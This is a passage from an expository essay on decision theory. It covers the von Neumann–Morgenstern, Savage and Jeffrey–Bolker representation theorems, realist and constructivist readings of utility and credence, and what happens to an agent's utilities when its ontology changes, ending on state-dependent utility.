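# Realist and Representational Readings of Utility Functions When an Agent's Ontology Changes

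## What the representation theorems prove about utility

A utility function describes what an agent wants by assigning numbers to outcomes or to propositions. On one view, the numbers measure something in the agent that helps to cause its preferences. On another, they only summarise those preferences. The dispute matters when an agent comes to believe a new model of the world, in which its old utility function may be undefined or ambiguous.

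Much of the case for treating utility as a mere summary of an agent's preferences rests on representation theorems. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, set out their common form. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, then there is a probability function and a utility function that together rank options by expected utility in the same order as the agent's preferences, and the pair is unique or nearly so. A preference is an agent's comparison of two options. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might yield, weighted by their probabilities. The theorems differ mainly in whether the agent compares lotteries, acts or propositions.

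Frank Ramsey began this line of work in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". As Gaifman and Liu (2017) recount in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Ramsey imagined a person choosing between options whose results depend on unknown facts. He tried to infer from the choices both how strongly the person believes various propositions and how much the person values the outcomes. Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely separated the problem of justifying claims about what rational belief and desire are like from the problem of measuring how strong a given person's beliefs and desires are. The elicitation below addresses the measurement problem.

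### Lotteries: von Neumann and Morgenstern

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, published in their 1944 book on game theory, takes probabilities as given. Their agent ranks lotteries, each of which yields outcomes with stated, objective probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage restates their proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) and credits them with almost all his ideas on the subject.

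The proof assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its comparisons are transitive. It also assumes independence, which means that an agent that prefers lottery *f* to lottery *g* also prefers a mixture of *f* with any third lottery *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. The last assumption is continuity, which means that if *g* lies between a worse lottery and a better one, the agent is indifferent between *g* and some mixture of the two. Given these assumptions, there is a function *U* on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of *U*. Any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking is a positive affine transformation of *U*, meaning it has the form *aU* + *b* with *a* positive. The zero and unit of utility are therefore arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but ratios of utility differences are fixed.

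Such a number can be found from an agent's choices between three outcomes, adapted from a kitchen example of Savage's. From best to worst, they are a six-egg omelet, a five-egg omelet and no omelet. The zero and unit of the scale can be chosen freely, so let the best outcome have utility 1 and the worst 0. The agent chooses between the five-egg omelet for certain and a lottery that yields the six-egg omelet with probability *p* and no omelet otherwise. Suppose it takes the lottery at *p* = 0.99, takes the sure omelet at *p* = 0.5, and is indifferent at *p* = 0.9. The expected utility of the lottery at *p* = 0.9 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the five-egg omelet has a utility of 0.9.

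The five-egg omelet's utility of 0.9 also constrains the agent's preferences between gambles it has not yet been offered. A fair coin toss between the five-egg omelet and nothing has an expected utility of 0.45, so the agent must prefer it to a 40 per cent chance of the six-egg omelet, which has an expected utility of 0.4. Changing the scale from 0 to 1 to 10 to 30 gives the five-egg omelet a utility of 28 but leaves every such preference the same.

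The 0.9 describes how the agent trades the second omelet against risk, not nine tenths of the satisfaction. If the agent ranked only the three omelets and no lotteries, 1, 0.2, 0 would describe it just as well as 1, 0.9, 0. Savage makes this point against Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in the eighteenth century that people maximise the expected "moral worth" of their money. It seemed "mystical" to Savage to speak of moral worth apart from probability.

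### Acts: Savage

Savage wanted to start without any probabilities. He defined a state as a description of the world in every relevant respect, a consequence as anything that may happen to the person, and an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and holds a sixth that may be good or rotten. These two possibilities are the states. One act is to break the sixth egg into the bowl, which gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. The cook could also break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

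The agent's preferences over acts must satisfy seven postulates:

- P1: the preferences form a complete and transitive order.
- P2, which comes out of what Savage calls the sure-thing principle: if two acts agree outside some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what they agree on.
- P3: the agent's ranking of consequences stays the same whatever event it learns of, unless it regards the event as virtually impossible.
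- P4: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the agent is not indifferent between all consequences.
- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the world into events so small that changing either act on any one of them, to any consequence whatever, leaves the preference standing.
- P7: if an agent prefers an act to every consequence that a second act could yield, it does not prefer the second act (and likewise with the preferences reversed). This carries the result over to acts with infinitely many consequences.

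Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) report Hartmann's 2020 proof that one postulate on the list, P3, follows from the others, and they show that the remaining six are independent of one another.

Savage derives probability before utility. In his example, a man chooses between a brown egg and a white egg and wins a dollar if the one he picks is good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. P4 ensures that he would pick the same egg if the prize were a penny. P6 allows numerical probabilities to be assigned to events, because the agent can compare any event with long sequences of coin tosses. Once events have probabilities, acts with finitely many consequences behave like lotteries, and Savage can apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument to them. It follows that the agent ranks acts by expected utility, using a unique probability function on events and a utility function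 on consequences that is unique up to positive affine transformation. Peter Fishburn and Savage later found, to Savage's surprise, that the utility function is also bounded.

Utility depends on the consequence alone, not on the state in which it occurs. Without this restriction, the probabilities are not unique. Even with it, Zynda (2000) observes in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes the expected-utility form.

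Savage defined a utility as a function that "arithmetizes the relation of preference among acts". He also thought it very important that preferences be observable, at least in principle, in decisions between acts rather than in answers to introspective questions. This sounds like the purest form of the view that utility summarises choice.

Savage was less strict in practice. He described a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Offered all three, the man takes the swim, and after that no offer can show how he ranks the shower against the beer. (W. Allen Wallis, a colleague, suggested asking the man to rank all three after telling him that two will be picked at random and he will get the one he ranked higher.) Savage wanted to check his own decisions for consistency, and for that purpose he thought it right to ask a person what he *would* do.

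Savage did not regard first reactions as final. He considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first pair was $500,000 for certain against a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 against a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Savage at first preferred the certain money in the first pair and the bigger prize in the second, and no utility function fits both preferences. When he laid the gambles out as a lottery with a hundred tickets, he saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice and that the remaining eleven offered the same choice in both pairs. He reversed his second preference and wrote that he had corrected an error. Savage's utility function therefore represents preferences that a person has already revised on reflection.

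The order also covers many acts that nobody could perform. Savage's kitchen table lists six consequences and two states, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from states to consequences. Each counts as an act, but the cook can choose only three. All 36 belong to the domain because of two assumptions that, as Gaifman and Liu point out, Savage uses without stating as postulates. The first is that for every consequence, some act yields it in every state (a constant act). The second is that any two acts can be combined into one that follows the first if an event occurs and the second if it does not. One of the 36 yields "five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed" even when the egg is rotten, though throwing away a rotten egg cannot destroy a good one. Gaifman and Liu's example is a traveller who must value having arrived by plane in a state in which the airline has cancelled the flight. They prove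 that two constant acts of unequal value are enough to derive utilities, provided that one wants them only for acts with finitely many consequences and only for consequences that some act yields with more than negligible probability. They still assume that any two acts can be combined, so the agent ranks far more acts than it could choose.

Savage's notion of a consequence also raises a problem. Savage considers someone who, before a picnic, can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning the suit is a consequence, P3 fails, because the preference reverses when the person learns that there will be no water nearby. Savage therefore reclassifies owning the suit as an act, whose consequences are such things as a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of the swim also depends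 on probabilities, since the swimmer may get cramp and, with cramp, may or may not drown. Broome considers this objection strong but not conclusive, because complete possible worlds might serve as true outcomes. Savage had himself conceded that a consequence is an idealization that perhaps nothing approximates well.

### Propositions: Jeffrey and Bolker

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction. In his theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The domain is a set of propositions closed under "not" and "or", with the impossible proposition removed. It is also atomless, meaning that every proposition in it divides into more specific ones, so none is a final outcome.

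In Broome's statement of the axioms, the agent's preference order is complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. The averaging axiom states that if *A* and *B* cannot both be true and the agent prefers *A* to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" ranks strictly between them. The last axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose the agent values two incompatible propositions equally, and each is joined by "or" to a third proposition that is incompatible with both and that the agent values differently. If the agent values the two resulting propositions equally, the original two must be equally probable. Under the axiom, the result of this test must be the same whatever the third proposition is. Broome admits that it is hard to explain why this should hold without presupposing expected utility, and he thinks Savage's P4 is no better in this respect.

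Given the axioms, there is a probability *P* and a desirability *U* (Jeffrey's utility) that represent the order, and when *A* and *B* are incompatible,

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*) *U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) *U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose that swimming without a cramp has probability 0.45 and desirability 6, and swimming with a cramp has probability 0.05 and desirability −4. Then the desirability of swimming is (0.45 × 6 + 0.05 × −4) / 0.5 = 2.5 / 0.5 = 5. This is the average desirability of the ways a swim might go, weighted by their probabilities given that there is a swim.

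The uniqueness result is weaker than Savage's. One may replace *U* by (*aU* + *b*) / (*cU* + *d*), with *ad* − *bc* positive, so long as one also multiplies the probability of each proposition by *cU* + *d*, and so long as these products are positive and the probability of a certainty remains 1. Let not swimming have probability 0.5 and desirability −5, so that the certain proposition "I swim or I do not" has desirability 0, and take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 1:

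| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim without cramp | 0.45 | 6 | 0.585 | 4.62 |
| Swim | 0.50 | 5 | 0.625 | 4.00 |
| Swim or no swim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swim with cramp | 0.05 | −4 | 0.04 | −5.00 |
| No swim | 0.50 | −5 | 0.375 | −6.67 |

Both versions have the same preference order and satisfy the averaging formula, but the agent assigns a swim a probability of 1/2 in one and 5/8 in the other. Its preferences are therefore not enough to determine its probabilities. The theorem gives a unique probability function, and a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation, only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower bound.

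According to Broome, Jeffrey regarded it as the main advantage of his theory that the agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what. The agent does not have to rank gambles in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, as it does in Savage's theory. But desirability in Jeffrey's theory is less closely tied to choice. Broome, citing Jeffrey, describes someone who would be justifiably pleased to *learn* that she was going to act in a certain way, because this would be a sign of good things to come, even though acting that way would do nothing to bring them about and she would do better to act otherwise. He concludes that the theory is best taken as a theory of valuation. A Jeffrey utility therefore summarises something broader than a pattern of choices, since an agent can rank rain against sunshine without ever being able to choose between them.

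### Enlarging the domain

Each proof starts from an order over a set of options that the theorist has already specified, and the conclusion holds for that set. Savage's framework shows this clearly because it contains no time at which the set could change. His person chooses a single policy, once and for all, that provides for every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" as a description of human powers but keeps it as an ideal for smaller problems. He considers the objection that a cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, and replies that there are then four states instead of two. This reply works if the cook has already thought of the question. With four states, the 36 functions become 6⁴ = 1,296, and no postulate connects the cook's order over the 36 with an order over the rest.

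When the cook first hears of soufflés, the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting gains an outcome that has no utility on the old scale. One cook may be indifferent between the six-egg omelet and an even chance of a soufflé or nothing, which gives the soufflé a utility of 2. Another, with the same preferences among omelets, may demand an 80 per cent chance of the soufflé, which gives 1.25. A third may dislike the idea so much that an even chance of a soufflé or the six-egg omelet is no better than nothing, which gives −1. All three satisfy the axioms on the larger domain and keep the old preferences among omelets. The axioms and the old preferences therefore leave one number free for each new outcome, and that number can take any value. Once the cook settles it by a single comparison with an old lottery, the ranking of all lotteries that involve soufflés follows.

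The same holds in Savage's system, though it takes more checking because each postulate that ranges over acts or consequences now covers new cases. P1 causes the most difficulty because it requires every new act to have a place in the order, and an agent that has only just conceived of a soufflé may have no settled comparison. Savage considered allowing gaps in the order but guessed, without exploring the idea, that it would not be fruitful.

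P2, by contrast, lets old preferences determine some new ones. Suppose the cook prefers "six-egg omelet if the egg is good, nothing if it is rotten" to "five-egg omelet if the egg is good, nothing if it is rotten". If the rotten-egg outcome in both acts changes from nothing to a soufflé, P2 requires the same preference, whatever the soufflé is worth. P4 plays a similar role for belief. If the cook bets the same way when the prize is a soufflé as when it is an omelet, the old probabilities still apply. P5 still holds because the old consequences already differ in value.

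P6 rules out one kind of novelty. Savage notes that his postulates do not allow a consequence of infinite value, such as Pascal took salvation to be. If an agent comes to conceive of something for which it would accept any odds, however long, Savage's theorem no longer applies to it. Such preferences also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

P3 is the postulate most exposed to a change in the agent's picture of the world, as opposed to a mere addition to the menu. Say the cook learns that eggs can carry salmonella. "Five-egg omelet" used to be a consequence. It now covers a wholesome meal and a dangerous one, and whether the cook prefers it to no omelet depends on the state of the eggs. By Savage's own treatment of the bathing suit it was an act all along. He would redescribe it and put finer consequences in its place, but the cook's old preferences contain no separate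 values for them. (Since P3 follows from the other postulates, its failure means that at least one of those has failed as well.)

Every proposition in Jeffrey's theory divides into others, which makes a split of this kind look less alarming, but those others all belong to the given set of propositions. A distinction that the agent could not previously draw is not in that set. If the swimmer learns to tell clean water from polluted and thinks them equally likely, the old desirability of 5 is compatible with 9 for clean water and 1 for polluted, with 5 for each, and with 1 for clean and 9 for polluted. The formula for the desirability of a disjunction requires the two values to average 5 only if the agent has some reason to keep the 5, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

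Enlarging the domain can also change how much the preferences determine about the old propositions. The second set of numbers in the table is admissible only while no proposition has a desirability of −20 or below. If we add "I drown", at −30, its new probability would be its old one multiplied by 1 + 0.05 × (−30) = −0.5, which is impossible because a probability can't be negative. So an attribution of belief that fitted the smaller body of preferences doesn't fit the larger one. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey give the same explanation for why other theories fix the numbers more tightly than theirs. Those theories use a richer body of preferences, including preferences about gambles that no causal process could bring about.

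## The realist and the representational reading told apart

Calling utility a summary of preferences leaves open what a preference is. It might be a pattern in an agent's choices, or a mental attitude that helps explain them. Whether utility is only a summary depends on a separate question, which is whether an agent has its utilities because of its preferences or the other way round. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, but they are easy to confuse, because someone who thinks economists shouldn't make claims about people's minds will probably doubt both that preferences are attitudes and that utilities cause anything.

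### What preferences are

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines behaviourism as the view that the preferences, beliefs and other mental states in social-scientific theories are only ways of redescribing behaviour. Mentalism is the view that these states are real phenomena, just as electrons are, even though neither can be observed directly. Psychologists have largely given up behaviourism, but it remains influential in economics through the "revealed preference" tradition.

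The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version in a 2008 essay, "The Case for Mindless Economics". According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. They also want every theory to represent choice, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

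Dietrich and List reply that sciences acquire new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, so economists have no reason to decide permanently what counts as evidence. Even if choices were the only evidence, a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to find out how people lived. A thing can also exist even if nobody can observe it. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical question too, and some theories hold that they settle for an option that is good enough. The point about archaeology is the strongest objection, because an economist can accept that choices are the only evidence and still hold that they are evidence *of* something else.

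Dietrich and List base their own argument for mentalism on scientific practice. The best theories of economic decision-making all contain some relation or function that plays the part of a preference or a belief. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept as real whatever their best theory requires, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Economics is a normal science, so economists should accept preferences and beliefs on the same terms as physicists accept quarks. Someone might object that the relation could exist without being mental. Dietrich and List reply that preferences motivate actions, and that this role is at least a sign of a mental state.

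The argument supports realism about utility less than realism about preferences. Dietrich and List count a theory as committed only to what appears in all its admissible models, and they accept that it matters little which of the many von Neumann–Morgenstern functions one assigns to an agent. These functions share only a ranking of lotteries and the ratios of utility differences, and the theorem derives the ratios from the ranking. So an economist could accept the argument, believe that preferences are mental states, and still regard utility as a convenient way of writing them down.

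In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. Against behaviourism, he argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and believes that both are open. Both men go to Bella Napoli. An observer cannot infer their preferences from this choice without knowing their beliefs, or their beliefs without knowing their preferences. Savage's theorem derives probability and utility together from a single preference order over acts, but this avoids the circularity only if the agent understands each act as the theorist describes it, which is again an assumption about the agent's beliefs.

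Guala takes a preference to be a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. His case against mentalism is that such a disposition can have many different causes. Suppose Tony once fell ill after a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, first on a gut feeling, then because he remembered the illness and decided against it, and finally out of habit. Guala would ascribe the same preference to him all three times.

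Tony's three causes are all psychological, but some other causes are not. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members each rank the candidates consistently, while their majority votes put Smith above Jones, Jones above Brown and Brown above Smith. A car buyer can form the same kind of cycle by comparing cars two at a time on comfort, speed and price, and always picking the one that is better on more of them. The buyer's cycle comes from saving mental effort, whereas the committee's comes from following a university rule and would end only if the rules changed.

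Dietrich and List could reply that the committee has mental states in their sense, because something in it plays the right role. Guala answers that no single science of the mental is likely to explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots. This part of their disagreement is about the word "mental". The variety of causes behind preferences matters more once the options change. Suppose Tony finds a new sausage that looks and smells like pepperoni but could not have made him ill. If he acts on his gut feeling, he will refuse it. If he reasons from the food poisoning, he may try it. If he acts from habit, he may have no habit that covers it. Three people with the same preferences among the old pizzas could therefore extend them to the new sausage in three different ways.

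This also counts against a common way of avoiding the dispute, saying that people choose only "as if" they maximised some function and that the model makes no claim about how they come to choose. Dietrich and List use a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker between models that match only an agent's choices and models that also match the process behind them. They apply it to an example of Amartya Sen's. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No preference order over apples fits both choices. The guest may be obeying a norm of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences over pairs of apple and occasion. These hypotheses all fit the guest's choices so far, but they may give different predictions for situations nobody has yet observed.

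Wakker grants that "as if" models are legitimate when the aim is only to explain and predict a limited range of phenomena, specified in advance. An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects or properties in terms of which it models the world. Wakker's condition fails when the ontology changes, because the agent's new options lie outside the range that the "as if" model was fitted to.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural view without hostility to mental states. Many philosophers are mentalists because they want decision theory to explain actions the way we ordinarily do, by citing a desire and a belief. David Lewis called decision theory the core of our common-sense theory of persons. Thoma imagines that she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting. Her flatmate explains the switch by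 saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down.

A decision model can't use "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea" as its outcomes, because her strict preference between them would reverse overnight. It needs more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a day without an important meeting, when there is enough coffee left for the flatmate. The flatmate's explanation cites her attitudes to taste and to being nervous. Citing her preference for one fully detailed outcome over another would explain very little. If we ask a child why she swapped one trading card for another, "because I preferred it" sounds like mockery. Thoma adds that someone making coffee half asleep may never form an attitude to the detailed outcome, even though her choices over the weeks are consistent. Thoma would let the preferences in the model stand for choices and infer the broader likes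 and dislikes from the pattern of those choices.

Thoma therefore holds that agents have mental states and denies only that the preferences in decision models are among them. She also accepts that the theorist must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs about them. So if an agent's ontology changes, even a behavioural account of its preferences has to reflect its new beliefs. She thinks the attitudes that explain behaviour are general. A taste for coffee can apply to a drink the person has never come across, whereas a ranking of detailed outcomes covers only the outcomes on the list.

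### Which way the explanation runs

Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, sets aside the question whether preferences are choices or attitudes. Constructivists, as he defines them, take preferences to be fundamental and regard the probabilities in a representation theorem as a construction that displays a pattern in them. Realists hold that the agent has credences (degrees of belief) that do not reduce to its preferences and that help to cause them. One can draw the same contrast for utility. The representational reading is constructivism about utility, and the realist reading is realism about it. Together with the question of what preferences are, this gives four positions:

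| | Preferences explain utility (constructivism) | Utility helps explain preferences (realism) |
|---|---|---|
| A preference is a pattern of choice (behaviourism) | Utility is a compact description of what the agent chooses or would choose. | Strengths of desire inside the agent help produce its choices, and "preference" is a name for the resulting pattern. |
| A preference is a mental attitude (mentalism) | The agent really does judge some options better than others, and utility is a compact description of these judgements. | The agent judges an option better because it more strongly desires what the option is likely to bring. |

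People tend to overlook the bottom left position. Thoma reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that someone prefers one option to another if and only if she evaluates it as better after taking everything relevant into account. This makes preference a state of mind, but someone who accepts it can still think that there are only comparisons, with no quantity underlying them. The cook who prefers a five-egg omelet to an 80 per cent chance of a six-egg omelet is making a real judgement, but it does not follow that the judgement came from a quantity of 0.9 inside her. So even a good argument against behaviourism does not refute the representational reading.

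Guala's dispositions could go in either column, because strengths of desire may or may not be among their causes, though he himself uses "utility" for an index of preferences. An "as if" modeller does not quite fit anywhere in the table, because he or she need not think that statements about an agent's utility are true. A constructivist thinks they are true if the agent has the right preferences.

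Realists have to say why one set of numbers describes the agent better than another. Zynda's paper of 2000, which noted that the same preferences can fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, gives a simple recipe for producing them. Take the probability function *p* from the theorem and replace it with

*b*(*E*) = 9*p*(*E*) + 1.

The new numbers run from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one. They do not add up as probabilities do, since *b*(*A* or *B*) = *b*(*A*) + *b*(*B*) − 1 when *A* and *B* are incompatible. The rule for combining belief with utility also changes. Acts are now ranked by the sum of *b*(*E*)*u* − *u* over the events *E*, where *u* is the utility of what the act yields in *E*. Since *b*(*E*)*u* − *u* = 9*p*(*E*)*u*, this sum is nine times the expected utility, and the order of acts stays the same.

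Suppose Savage's cook thinks the sixth egg is 80 per cent likely to be good. As before, the six-egg omelet has a utility of 1, the five-egg omelet 0.9 and no omelet 0. Ignoring the waste of an egg, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.8 and throwing it away has 0.9. In Zynda's version, *b* is 8.2 for a good egg and 2.8 for a rotten one. Breaking the egg into the bowl then scores (8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 7.2, and throwing it away scores (8.2 × 0.9 − 0.9) + (2.8 × 0.9 − 0.9) = 8.1. The cook throws the egg away on either description, and no other preference between acts could distinguish the two descriptions.

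One might answer that only what all such belief functions have in common is real. Zynda argued that anyone who holds this view consistently can treat only the ranking of events from less to more likely as real. Elliott reports that Zynda combined this position with the view that attributing probabilities and utilities is essentially a way of interpreting preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. Real people violate the conditions the theorems place on preferences, as Savage did when he first saw Allais's gambles. If we defined belief and utility by the theorems, such people would have neither. For an agent that does meet the conditions, the theorem shows that we *can* describe it as maximising expected utility, but Zynda's recipe shows that we can also describe it differently. Stipulating that "degree of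 belief" means the number the theorem delivers would give an agent with suitable preferences probabilistic beliefs by definition, but nothing would follow about how confident it is in the ordinary sense.

A constructivist can accept these objections by giving up any claim to define the ordinary notions and using "utility" as a technical term for a feature of orderly preferences. The drawback is that an agent whose preferences have gaps then has no utility function over the options in question. An agent that has just changed its ontology and has not yet compared its new options has such gaps.

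### Elliott's kinds of realism

Elliott responds to Zynda by asking when two representations are two ways of writing down the same psychology. He compares six that all yield the same preferences. The table shows which of them each view counts as equivalent to the standard one in the first row:

| Belief function and rule | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
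|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, with expected utility | same | same | same | same |
| 10*p*, with expected utility | different | same | same | same |
| 9*p* + 1, with Zynda's rule | different | different | same | same |
| 10 to the power *p*, with a rule that multiplies | different | different | same | same |
| A distorted *p*, with an attitude to risk that undoes the distortion | different | different | different | same |
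| Another probability function, with utilities that vary by state | different | different | different | same |

The numerical realist thinks that at most one set of numbers correctly represents an agent's credences. Elliott suspects that beginners often assume this, and he thinks the philosopher Alan Hájek also assumes it in his reply to Zynda. Elliott objects that a credence is a state of a person, not a function, and that several functions might represent the same state, as several numbers can represent the same temperature.

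The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, and scalar realists apply the same reasoning to credence. If we keep the utilities and the rule fixed, we can multiply every credence by ten without changing any preference. The scalar realist concludes that only the ratios between credences matter, and that multiplying them all by ten is like changing from metres to inches.

Structural realism, which Elliott favours, also allows the rule to change along with the numbers. He compares it with the measurement of length. We usually add the lengths of two parts to get the length of the whole. If we replace each length *x* with 10<sup>*x*</sup>, we have to multiply instead, but the objects are as long as they were. Physical laws must be rewritten to match. Under Hooke's law, the force on a spring is a constant *k* times the distance it is stretched. A distance of 0 becomes 1 on the new scale, so the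 old formula would give an unstretched spring a force of *k*. The rewritten law avoids this error and still describes the same spring.

Elliott needs a limit on such rewriting, or "same structure" would mean no more than "same preferences" and his view would collapse into constructivism. He lays down these conditions for the basic case:

- A single conversion rule must turn each credence value in one theory into a credence value in the other, whatever the event, and another must do so for utilities.
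- Credences and utilities must remain independent, so that any permitted credences can go with any permitted utilities.
- Matching pairs of credences and utilities must give the same preferences.

Zynda's version meets the conditions, but the version with state-varying utilities does not, because the same consequence has different values in different states and no single rule could convert the old value into all of them. Elliott extends the conditions to theories with an additional component, to deal with the version with a distorted *p*. Suppose the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.64, the square of 0.8, and her attitude to risk restores the 0.8 by taking the square root. On the usual interpretation, this cook has a real attitude to risk, which plays no part in the standard cook's psychology. Even if we take the 0.64 and the attitude to risk together as one way of having the credence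 that *p* represents, the 0.64 is only a component of that credence.

This clarifies what a realist claims, but it gives us no way to tell from preferences alone which of two psychologies an agent has, because the two cooks make the same choices between all acts. A realist who thinks the cooks differ has to look for the difference elsewhere, for example in what they report or how they reach their decisions.

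### The same taxonomy for utility

Elliott's four views concern credence. He remarks that few accept the numerical view of utility, which would imply that the five-egg omelet has a utility of 0.9 and not 28, its value on the other scale used earlier. For utility, the counterpart of scalar realism is the view that only ratios of differences are real. On this view, the fact about the cook is that the five-egg omelet's utility lies nine tenths of the way from that of no omelet to that of the six-egg omelet.

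Elliott's conditions cover utilities as well as credences, so they also determine what structural realism about utility would be. Replacing each utility *u* by 10 to the power *u* gives the three omelets values of 10, 7.94 and 1. An act's score is then the product of its outcomes' values, each raised to the power of its probability. Breaking the egg into the bowl scores 10^0.8 × 1^0.2 = 6.31, and throwing it away scores 7.94. Each score is 10 to the power of the act's expected utility, so the order of acts stays the same. On the new scale, the five-egg omelet lies about 77 per cent of the way from the lowest value to the highest, instead of 90 per cent. A structural realist would count both scales as descriptions of the same desires and would say that the 90 per cent figure holds only relative to a rule that adds probability-weighted values.

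The distorted credence has a counterpart in utility. Suppose a cook would get satisfactions of 1, 0.81 and 0 from the three omelets, and her caution leads her to take square roots before averaging. She has the same preferences as a cook whose desires are 1, 0.9 and 0. The two cooks have the same psychology if the square root is only part of the notation, but they differ if caution is a separate trait, which another cook with the same satisfactions might lack. A constructivist recognises no difference in either case, and Savage took this side against Bernoulli.

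The realist about utility also makes the causal claim that an agent's utilities exist apart from its preferences and can stay the same while its beliefs change. A machine that stored a utility function and used it to choose its actions would be a clear case. If the cook learns that the egg is probably rotten, the realist predicts her new preferences from her old utilities and her new credences. The constructivist can make much the same prediction as long as the set of states stays fixed, because Savage's order already contains the cook's preferences conditional on each event she has thought of, though not on possibilities she has never conceived.

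Realism does not fill this gap by itself. Every conversion in the table changes the numbers attached to events or outcomes already in the domain. When the cook first hears of soufflés, a realist can say that something in her may determine how much she will want one. But to know how much, the realist would have to know what she wants from food, and a list of her utilities for omelets does not include that.

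### Ana before she hears of microbes

Suppose Ana has never heard of microbes. She prefers clean water to dirty water and judges how clean it is by its look, smell and taste. Let clear water have a utility of 1 and foul water a utility of 0. She is indifferent between slightly cloudy water and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of clear water and a 30 per cent chance of foul water, so slightly cloudy water has a utility of 0.7.

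For the constructivist, the 0.7 is another way to state this indifference and others like it. The strength of Ana's preference for clean water consists only of such comparisons, whether they are dispositions to choose or judgements she makes. If someone asks whether she cares about clear water or about water that will not make her ill, the constructivist can look for a comparison that distinguishes the two. For instance, she may already refuse clear water from a well whose users have fallen ill. If she makes no such comparison, her utility function doesn't distinguish them either.

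For the realist, the 0.7 measures something in Ana that helps to produce her comparisons, perhaps a desire for water that looks a certain way or a desire to stay well. If clear water has always been safe in her experience, either desire could have led to her preferences, so there may already be a fact about what she wants that her preferences don't reveal. But she may simply want clean water, and her idea of cleanness may not separate how water looks from what it does to her. In that case, clear water full of microbes has no definite value for her yet, even if her desire for clean water is as real as the realist thinks.

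## State-dependent utility: why choices do not fix values

Savage's theorem gives an agent a single probability function only because it assumes that the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. Many ordinary preferences do not fit this assumption. An extra thousand pounds may be worth much less to someone who is too ill to enjoy it, or much more if it would pay for her care. Her utility is then state-dependent, meaning that it depends on both the consequence *x* and the state *s* in which she receives it, so we have to write it as *u*(*x*, *s*) instead of *u*(*x*).

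Insurance economists routinely assume state-dependent utility without difficulty, but it causes problems when someone tries to infer beliefs and values from choices. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a person who buys health insurance. She may think an injury likely, or she may think it unlikely but expect it to cost her a great deal. The purchase fits both explanations equally well.

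### The same choices from different values

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let *p* and *u* be the probability function and the state-independent utility function that Savage's theorem gives for some agent. Let *q* be any other probability function that is positive wherever *p* is, and define

*v*(*x*, *s*) = (*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)) · *u*(*x*).

An act *f* yields the consequence *f*(*s*) in state *s*. Its expected utility according to *q* and *v* is

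Σ *q*(*s*) · *v*(*f*(*s*), *s*) = Σ *q*(*s*) · (*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)).

The *q*'s cancel, and a state with zero probability under *q* adds nothing to either sum. Every act therefore keeps its score, so the ranking of acts does not change.

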